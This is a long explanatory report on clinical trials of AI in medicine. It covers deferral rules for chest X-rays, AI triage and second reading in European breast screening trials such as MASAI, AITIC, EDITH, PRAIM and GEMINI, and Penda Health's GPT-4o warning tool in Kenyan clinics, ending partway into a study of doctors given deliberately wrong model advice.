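Researchers have usually simulated the doctors by adding random errors to the correct answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used real readings of the 324 chest X-rays from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The program alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. A rule that chose between them did no better than the program, at 92.0%. When the rule could also choose a radiologist who saw the program's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

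That jump calls for some caution. Sun and colleagues had to merge the radiologists into one average reader, and the rule did just as well when it was given only the condition in question and not the image. It had apparently learned which kind of reader to trust for each disease, which a hospital could write down as a short list.

Deferral can also split a single case between a person and an AI. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), a person answers only the questions where their judgment would add the most useful information to the AI's assessment. In a test on reviews of scientific papers, human judgments on three of ten aspects predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as judgments on all ten. However, a language model had extracted those judgments from existing reviews, so the result may overstate how well the method works.

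### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first examined the scan without marks and could then see the program's marks on suspicious areas.

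Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table also includes interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The workload figures come from the earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues of the first 80,033 women.

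| | Sorted by software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Screen readings, first 80,033 women | 46,345 | 83,231 (software group: 44.3% fewer) |

The main aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, which for interval cancers was a 20% increase. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. The press release presented the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are compatible with changes from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

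The gain in sensitivity is firmer (*p* = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the software group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly formed groups of almost equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the software group had 65 more in total. Chance may account for a few of these. Others would probably have surfaced only after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. In the first 80,033 women, the software group had 60 cancers still confined to the milk ducts, against 38 in the other group, and low-grade tumours of this type may never become dangerous. Later screening rounds should help distinguish between these explanations, because earlier detection now would mean fewer cancers to find next time.

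A radiologist read every scan in both groups. MASAI therefore compares one reader plus software with two readers, and does not directly test leaving scans unread. ecancer reports that Jessie Gommers, the first author, also said the trial does not support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

The radiologists seem to have kept real as well as formal authority over recall. Under the protocol, they were supposed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. The software did control how many radiologists read each scan. Lång and colleagues also showed the radiologists the scores, hoping to make them slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall women with high ones. This was a deliberate use of a bias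 that other designers try to suppress. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so there was no sign of harm, but Lång and colleagues warned that over-reliance on the software could grow once studies had shown it to be safe.

The software was also out of date by the time the results appeared. MASAI used version 1.7, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024, as Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Any trial that waits two years for interval cancers will have this problem. Swedish regions have not waited for newer trials. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many have begun to use AI-supported screening.

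### AITIC: scans that no doctor reads

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further with the same version of Transpara. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) studied 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI strategy, scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any doctor reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help.

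The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. The trial's limit was a relative increase of 5%, and the increase was 14.8%, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the AI strategy clearly failed on recalls, and a larger trial would probably not have changed that result.

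Extra recalls also use up some of the time saved. At one minute per reading, the strategy saved about 660 hours. At an hour per recalled woman, the additional recalls cost about 220. (These are the Norwegian time estimates. Nearly half of the Spanish women had tomosynthesis, a layered X-ray that takes longer to read, so the true saving was probably larger.)

Both strategies ran in parallel on the same women. Two other radiologists read all 31,301 scans without AI, so doctors saw even the scans that the program labelled normal. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the program labelled 19,917 scans as normal, and 11 of these came from women whose cancers were found only by the radiologists working without AI. In routine use, all 11 women would have been told their scans were clear.

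This design makes the comparison of detection rates precise, because each woman serves as her own control. But two doctors still read the scans that the software would have left unread, so the trial cannot show what happens to women after an all-clear from software alone. For the same reason, the absence of reported harm is only weak evidence that leaving those scans unread is safe. The trial also could not compare interval cancers between the strategies.

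Eleven cancers in 19,917 scans is about 0.55 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.0. This counts only cancers that the standard readers noticed. Other data, including the Norwegian records in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, give similar results for how many cancers score low.

| Source of the scans | Share scoring 1 to 7 | Cancers among them, out of all that the readers found |
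|---|---|---|
| MASAI, software group, first analysis | 76% | 6 of 244 (2.5%) |
| AITIC, standard readers | 64% | 11 of 198 (5.6%) |
| Norwegian records | 71% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) |

A lower cut-off would miss fewer cancers. In the Norwegian records, if doctors had skipped only the scans scored 1 to 5, this would have reduced reading by 55% and missed 2.2% of the cancers.

The higher detection rate in Córdoba came from the 11,384 scans that two radiologists read with AI support, where the AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard readers missed. A programme could treat those scans in the same way and still give every low-scoring scan one reader. That would reduce the number of readings by about 32% instead of 64%, and the single reader might catch most of the 11 cancers. Catching all 11 would require reading about 1,800 low-scoring scans per cancer, which is some 30 hours of work.

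Anyone who wants a guarantee before leaving scans unread will have to leave fewer of them unread. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a program to set scans aside while calculating an upper limit on the cancer rate among them. It could set aside between 13% and 22% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether it aimed to keep 98% or 95% of the cancers for review. Their program is different from Transpara and was fitted to far fewer cancers, so these results don't show how Transpara would perform. But a low cancer rate is hard to prove for any product. Even if 1,000 unread scans contained no cancer, one could say with 99% confidence only that the true rate was below 4.6 per 1,000, which is not far below the rate in all screened women.

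### Copenhagen and Norway

Before the Spanish trial began, doctors in Copenhagen considered leaving some scans unread. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, describes how researchers tested the idea on 114,421 past screenings. Software working alone, set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, would have recalled 5,825 healthy women, compared with 2,107 for the radiologists. The results were much better when the software alone cleared women with the lowest scores and recalled those with the highest, and two radiologists read the remaining scans. This mixed arrangement had a sensitivity of 69.7%, against 70.8% for the radiologists, and a specificity of 98.6%, against 98.1%.

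The programme nevertheless adopted a more cautious approach. Since November 2021, Transpara has counted as the first reader of low-risk scans and one radiologist as the second. If they disagree, the scan goes to a consensus list, and a radiologist always makes the final decision. Two radiologists still read all other scans, with the software's help.

RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that reading work fell by 33.5%, the share of women with cancer detected rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures compare an earlier period with a later one, so other changes may have contributed. The later group seems to have included more women with a long gap since their last scan, which gives tumours more time to grow, although detection also appeared higher when comparing women with similar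 gaps. The follow-up lasted only 180 days, too short to reveal missed cancers. In 2026, more than four years after the launch, Vejborg still listed interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, as the next thing to report.

By the end of 2022, the remaining readers in Copenhagen had recalled 215 women from 53,438 low-risk scans, and 14 of the women had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous scan. The radiologists could compare the two scans, but the software had no earlier images. Later software could use the old scans too, so the radiologists may lose this advantage.

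Finding each of those 14 cancers took about 3,800 readings, or 64 hours at a minute per reading, plus some 14 hours spent examining healthy women. In MASAI, finding one cancer among low-scoring scans took about 5,000 readings. A programme that leaves such scans unread is in effect judging that the roughly two working weeks a radiologist would need to find one more cancer are better spent on other work. That could well be right in a region with a long queue of women with symptoms.

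Using software to sort scans saves less of radiologists' working time than the reduction in reading suggests. Hovda and colleagues calculated that screen reading takes 9% of the working time of radiologists at Norway's breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers would free only about 4.5%. If the recall rate also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the software saved. They consider replacing one reader the most that is possible at present, given the European guidelines and their understanding of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight. They add that oversight still needs to be defined, and that the definition might come to allow software to read low-risk scans alone.

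Norway is also running the next large randomised trial. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two parts, both using Transpara. AIMS 1 began in November 2024 and aims to recruit about 140,000 women. One radiologist reads low-risk scans and two read the rest, and they see the software's result only if a scan reaches the consensus meeting. AIMS 2, planned for about 40,000 women, also gives medium-risk scans a single reader and lets radiologists see the software's results from the start. Unlike MASAI, AIMS 1 could show whether sorting works when the software cannot influence the first reading. Comparing the two parts will be less informative because they differ in hospitals and cut-offs as well as in what readers see.

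### How sorting can fail

A deferral rule relies on past cases, so it is least dependable for patients who differ from them. In Córdoba, 9 of the 11 cancers in scans labelled normal were in tomosynthesis images, although fewer than half of the women had that type of scan. This suggests that one cut-off may not suit both kinds of image, though the numbers are small. Performance can also change from one hospital to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who ran Google's mammography system in the background at 12 British sites had to reset its thresholds because the scans differed too much from the earlier data.

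In the Swedish programme, a woman who reports a lump can be recalled even if her scan looks normal. Among the women in MASAI with scores of 1 to 9, symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls. Software that analyses only the scan would miss these symptoms, so a programme in which doctors don't read every scan needs a separate way for women with symptoms to reach a doctor.

Software updates are another problem because they can change what a score means. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans. The newer version was better overall. Among 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the number with scores of 1 to 7 fell from 32 to 10. If nobody read scans with those scores, 22 fewer of these cancers would be missed after the update. But 11 cancers dropped from a score of 10 to a lower one, and in three of these both radiologists had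 seen clear grounds for suspicion. Under the Swedish rule, one radiologist instead of two would read such a scan after the update.

The newer version, 2.1, did no better with interval cancers. It gave low scores to 67 of the 200 in the data, compared with 61 for version 1.7. It also gave more scans a score of 10, so two doctors would have to read more of them. A hospital can rescore its old scans like this before it installs an update, although that can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. The MASAI researchers are keeping their images so that they can be rescored.

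Sorting also changes the mix of scans that doctors read, which the formula doesn't account for. Its values of *s* and *f*, which describe how well a doctor reads, come from doctors who saw the full mixture. In Córdoba, the scans left for radiologists contained about 20 detected cancers per 1,000 instead of six or seven. Readers who expect more cancer may recall women more readily, which could explain part of the rise in recalls. Readers would also see far fewer normal scans, and nobody knows how well a radiologist trained mainly on suspicious scans would read. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 14 had more than five years' experience, nearly all of it presumably gained before sorting.

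Readers of low-scoring scans have the opposite difficulty. At the rate found in MASAI, a radiologist who read 5,000 such scans in a year would find one cancer. The 1951 report containing the Fitts list warned that people are bad at watching for rare events, and a single reader has no colleague to catch a lapse. Leaving the scans unread would spare radiologists the tedium, but the programme would stop learning what they would have found. It could still find out by sending them a random sample of low-scoring scans, but the sample would have to be large, because even 10,000 of these scans might contain only two cancers that a reader could find.

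## Breast screening where a doctor settles disagreements with the software

The National Health Service (NHS) is testing AI as a second reader in breast screening. One person and the software read each scan separately, and people arbitrate if the two disagree about whether to recall the woman. The software replaces one of the two human readers that NHS rules currently require. The trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

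The trial's register entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arrangements, which the researchers assign at random to clinic days. Some women get two human readers, some get one reader followed by AI, and for the rest AI sorts the scans first, much as in Sweden. In the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), the organisers promise that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. That may be true of recalls, but if the single reader and the AI both clear a scan, as they will for most women, nobody else reads it under the published procedure. The reader and the AI therefore make the final decision together when they agree on an all-clear, and people alone settle disagreements.

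### Google's system against the first reader

Two linked papers published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026, both co-written by Google employees, tested one AI system in this role. The first, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, applied it to old scans from 115,973 women at five British services and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

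The AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers. Among the flagged cancers that the researchers could check, it had marked the exact lesion in only 58%. The researchers also calculated that if the AI replaced one of the two readers, the number of cancers flagged by at least one of the pair would rise by 18% to 20%, depending on the local arbitration rule.

### What arbitration gained and lost

That calculation does not include arbitration, where people make the final decision. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this step with the same system. Their sample was 50,000 women from two London centres, or 45,602 after exclusions. They paired the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's or the AI's. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every scan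 that either reader marked for recall.

Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, settled 8,732 cases. They looked first at the images, including any from the previous screening round, and then at the earlier opinions. The AI's opinion was shown as boxes around suspicious areas, without a score. The scans were years old, so the arbiters' decisions affected no patient.

The counts below follow from the percentages that Warren and colleagues published.

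| | Two human readers: flagged by either | Still recalled after arbitration | Human reader and AI: flagged by either | Still recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screening round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Healthy women (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

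Before arbitration, one human reader paired with AI flagged 70 more cancers than two human readers. After arbitration, the pairing with AI was ahead by only 9 cancers, with roughly 130 fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), so the AI was an adequate replacement for the second reader, but almost none of the earlier detection it had seemed to offer remained.

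In the AI arm, arbitration dismissed about 3,860 false alarms and 117 cancers. The arbiters kept 93% of the flagged cancers that the original screening had found, but this figure favors people because it counts only cancers that the original readers had caught. With cancers that surfaced later, the arbiters did no better than chance. They dismissed 75% of the flags on women with these cancers and 73% of the flags on healthy women. Distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation, because the arbiters were equally unable to pick out the later cancers when both readers were human, dismissing 59% and 60% of the flags, respectively.

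The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 lost cancers, and the first reader alone had flagged the other 24. Of the 93, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. The arbiters also correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Accepting every AI flag they rejected would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. Only one in 26 of the additional women recalled would have had cancer, compared with one in five of those the arbiters did recall.

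Recalling the women might not have led doctors to all 93 cancers. Warren and colleagues knew the true location in 84 cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these and the right place in the other 48. In 24 of those 48, it had marked nowhere else.

Using the Norwegian estimate of one hour of work per recalled woman, following the AI's flags would have taken 26 hours per cancer, or 50 if doctors could have found only the 48 cancers it marked correctly. Radiologists in Copenhagen spent about 78 hours on each cancer they found among low-risk scans. Judged by working time alone, a programme that pays for those low-risk readings should hesitate to discard the AI's flags. But following them would have put 2,307 more healthy women through an anxious wait, and doctors might have been unable to confirm some of the tumours so early.

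Using AI as one reader also increases arbitration. Arbitrated cases rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, but their published counts give a reduction of about a third at each centre if an arbitration takes as long as five readings, as they assume. Some services let radiographers read scans but not arbitrate, so the AI could save radiographers' time while adding to the work of radiologists, who are in shorter supply.

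Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) raise the same concern in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations. When AI replaced one reader, detection stayed about the same, but the effect on recalls was uncertain. The pooled estimate was a 12% rise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 10% fall to a 39% rise. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

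### The same system in live clinics

Google's system also ran at 12 sites across two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, for about two months at each service. It processed 9,266 new cases, and its results did not influence anyone's care. The AI typically finished 17.7 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading came after 2.08 days. A woman whose result must still wait for a human reader gains little from that speed, but a clinic could use it to move suspicious scans to the front of the queue.

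The recall rates differed from those on the old scans. At one service the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other 12.3% against 5.3%. At least 7% of all women would have gone to arbitration only because the AI flagged them. The researchers had aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, so after about two weeks they raised the threshold for a flag. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for human readers at both services, which left the second service still well outside the limit.

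*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* attributes the problem largely to the age of the data. The researchers had set the thresholds using scans from 2016, and services had since introduced newer X-ray machines. Even among the 2016 scans, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Human readers had also begun recalling fewer women.

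In live use, the AI would still score a randomly chosen scan with cancer above a randomly chosen healthy one 98% of the time, the same as on the old scans. But the cut-off that turned its scores into decisions no longer worked. Recalibration can fix this if someone notices the problem. The researchers noticed because recall rates are available within days, but missed cancers take years to appear. The live run included only 73 cancers, too few to show how many the higher threshold would miss.

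Existing systems and procedures also caused difficulties. The NHS record system required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not provide, and eight of the nine services interviewed still used paper to pass scans from one reader to the next.

### A second look in Germany and an extra panel in Scotland

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, from the German company Vara, tagged just over half of the scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. If the radiologist accepted the alert, the scan went to the usual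 consensus conference.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. A second radiologist read each scan independently and might have found some of these cancers anyway.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the viewer with AI support, and a woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read the scan and how suspicious the software rated it.

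| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The finding that AI support did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. The adjustment is sensible, and a placebo comparison showed no sign of remaining bias, but the radiologists may have had reasons for their choices that are not in the data. More than half of the additional cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have become dangerous.

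The "normal" tags may have encouraged automation bias. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where radiologists could not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 23 per 100,000. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 on the rest, and they may have saved some of that time by looking less carefully.

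*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, which used Mia, a program from Kheiron Medical, on scans from 10,889 women. Two people read every scan as usual, with arbitration where needed, and did not see the AI's result until they had finished. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three arbiters reviewed her scan again.

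Arbiters reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, which raised the total found from 106 to 117. Arbiters had already considered and cleared four of those 11 before they saw the AI's result. The extra panel increased reading work by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. De Vries and colleagues also report a possible 31% cut in workload, but this comes from a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was normal.

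GEMINI also had problems in live use. Because of an old coding error, scans from 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the program beforehand, but there was no time, and the program flagged more women than it had in earlier tests at the same site.

The German radiologists recalled a woman after 24% of alerts, and the Scottish arbiters after only 4% of flags. The quality of the flags probably explains this difference more than attitudes to AI do. About 9 in 100 of the German alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of the Scottish flags. The German software issued alerts only for highly suspicious scans, whereas Mia's threshold sent 12% of all women to the extra panel. The Scottish arbiters cleared 1,290 women, and how many of them will turn out to have cancer won't be known until the three-year follow-up.

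### Keeping the cancers without the false alarms

In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), both of Google, respond to the 93 cancers on which arbiters overruled the software by calling for research on how to build experts' trust and make AI results easier to explain. More trust alone would be a poor remedy because nearly all of the software's disputed flags are wrong, so arbiters would also accept more false alarms. After the London study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options, which seems reasonable given how often its disputed flags are wrong.

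Explanations would help if they let arbiters tell good flags from bad ones. Google's system calculates a score for each box but does not display it. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence and the type of abnormality. They also suggest reducing stray marks, which were unusually common in the cancers where arbiters overruled the AI. But in the 36 cases where the AI marked the wrong place, a clear explanation would probably make arbiters more confident in rejecting the flag.

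Earlier images may matter more. They were available for 75% of the 93 cancers where arbiters overruled the software, but for only about half of all the cases that the London arbiters settled in the AI arm. In GEMINI, the most common reason for dismissing a flag, given in 54% of cases, was that the breast had not changed noticeably since the last scan. Google's system does not use earlier scans, and the arbiters knew this. A version that used them could avoid many false alarms and give arbiters less reason to assume that it had missed something obvious. But it might also learn to dismiss slow-growing cancers, as people do, because they change little between scans.

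Outcome feedback is harder to provide. The London readers trained on a ten-minute video and 100 cases with known results, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. In routine work, an arbiter who wrongly dismisses a flag may not find out for three years, if ever. Because about 96% of the dismissals in London were correct, arbiters will mostly learn from experience to keep dismissing flags. A programme could instead build training sets from old dismissed flags, with a much higher proportion of cancers than usual. This would work only if the cancers look different from harmless changes, and the arbiters' results with cancers diagnosed later give some reason to doubt that they do.

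Changing the rules of arbitration avoids this difficulty. Warren and colleagues mention a proposal to recall women directly when the AI is very confident. The software would then make the final decision on some recalls, though doctors would still examine the women and make the diagnosis. In EDITH's sorting arm, by contrast, scans with very high scores always go to arbitration, even if both human readers have cleared them. People keep the final say there, but a panel must still agree to recall a woman with a faint cancer, and the same kind of panel in London dismissed most of these cancers.

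A third possibility is to give arbiters more than two choices. They now either recall a woman immediately or, in effect, send her away for three years. Warren and colleagues also mention earlier follow-up and additional imaging, which fit the results best. If arbiters can't tell a later cancer from a harmless change on a mammogram, an ultrasound or another scan after a year would give them information that they couldn't get from discussing the same image for longer. Offering this to every woman whose flag was dismissed would be expensive, so a programme would probably have to limit it to those with the highest scores.

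No trial has yet compared these remedies. EDITH will test the second-reader arrangement on patients, with a target of one additional cancer per 1,000 women and no more than two additional recalls. In the London study, the final detection rate was only 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women higher in the AI arm. EDITH's second-reader arm will probably miss its detection target unless its arbiters accept more of the AI's correct flags or its AI systems produce more convincing ones. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, and the final one only after a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up.

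## Clinic visits where a language model warns and the clinician decides

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, usually see patients on their own. In 2025 Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes during the visit and warns them about possible mistakes. The officer still makes every decision about tests, diagnosis and treatment.

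### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its first large test. The tool runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines. Each time the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the model everything she has entered so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she may then leave her decision unchanged. If she changes it, the model checks the new version.

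Penda had to find the right moment for a warning. An earlier version gave advice only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check as the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and were uncomfortable taking it back.

Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home.

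### Fewer errors in the notes, no clear change in patients

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The comparison covers 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. The paper's summary reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. The model ran silently for officers without access, so the researchers could see which warnings those officers would have received.

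To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After a month to get used to the tool, officers with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than officers without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool still had a treatment error, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

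The raters saw only the notes, however, and AI Consult encouraged officers to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in what officers recorded rather than in what they did. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, though this is more likely to have made a real difference look smaller than to have created a false one. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and employed several of the co-authors.

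When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths, one in each group. The model had produced red warnings in both cases. One officer had no access to the tool, and the other may never have seen the warnings because the display was still unreliable in the first weeks.

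A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 103 officers and 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

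The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helps patients recover, but it did not rule out a moderate benefit either, because it had only enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Some officers in the control group had probably used the tool in the earlier study, and anything they had learned from it would have made the groups more alike.

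A panel of Kenyan family physicians again found better notes in the AI group. The odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were about 70% higher in that group, as were the odds of an appropriate treatment plan.

### Getting officers to act on a red warning

A visit was "left in red" if the model's last check on some part of the record still produced a red warning. When Penda first installed the tool, 35% to 40% of visits were left in red, whether or not officers could see the warnings. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound, which suggested that officers were missing or ignoring good advice.

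In March 2025 Penda began to promote the tool more actively. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers told officers how often they left visits in red and how they ranked among their peers. Managers also persuaded them to write their notes during the visit, since a warning about a drug comes too late if the patient has already collected the drug. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

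| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4%, not clearly different from zero | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3%, not clearly different from zero | 12.7% |

Coaching may not fully explain the difference. Penda also sped up the tool and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. But the pattern could help explain the later trial's results, since the researchers added no incentives to follow the advice. Agweyu and colleagues' panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from that trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers followed only 19.5% in full and 57.3% in part.

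Officers completely rejected the other 232 warnings. The published counts imply that the panel considered only 18 of these rejections, or about 8%, justified. More than half would have to be justified for overriding the warnings to be better than following them. The panel judged from the record, though, and an officer may know things that aren't in it. In the earlier study, some officers complained that the model flagged injections for patients who could not keep tablets down, or recommended drugs that were unavailable locally. Such cases would have to be very common to raise the justified share from 8% to half.

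A stronger model than GPT-4o would produce better warnings, but most of GPT-4o's warnings were already good. The larger loss came from officers not acting on them.

The panel considered 42 of the 1,000 warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an officer whose ranking improves when she clears red warnings has a reason to follow those too. She may also take a green tick as approval. In the first study, raters found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the model's last check of the treatment was green.

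### When the advice is deliberately wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to bad advice from a language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

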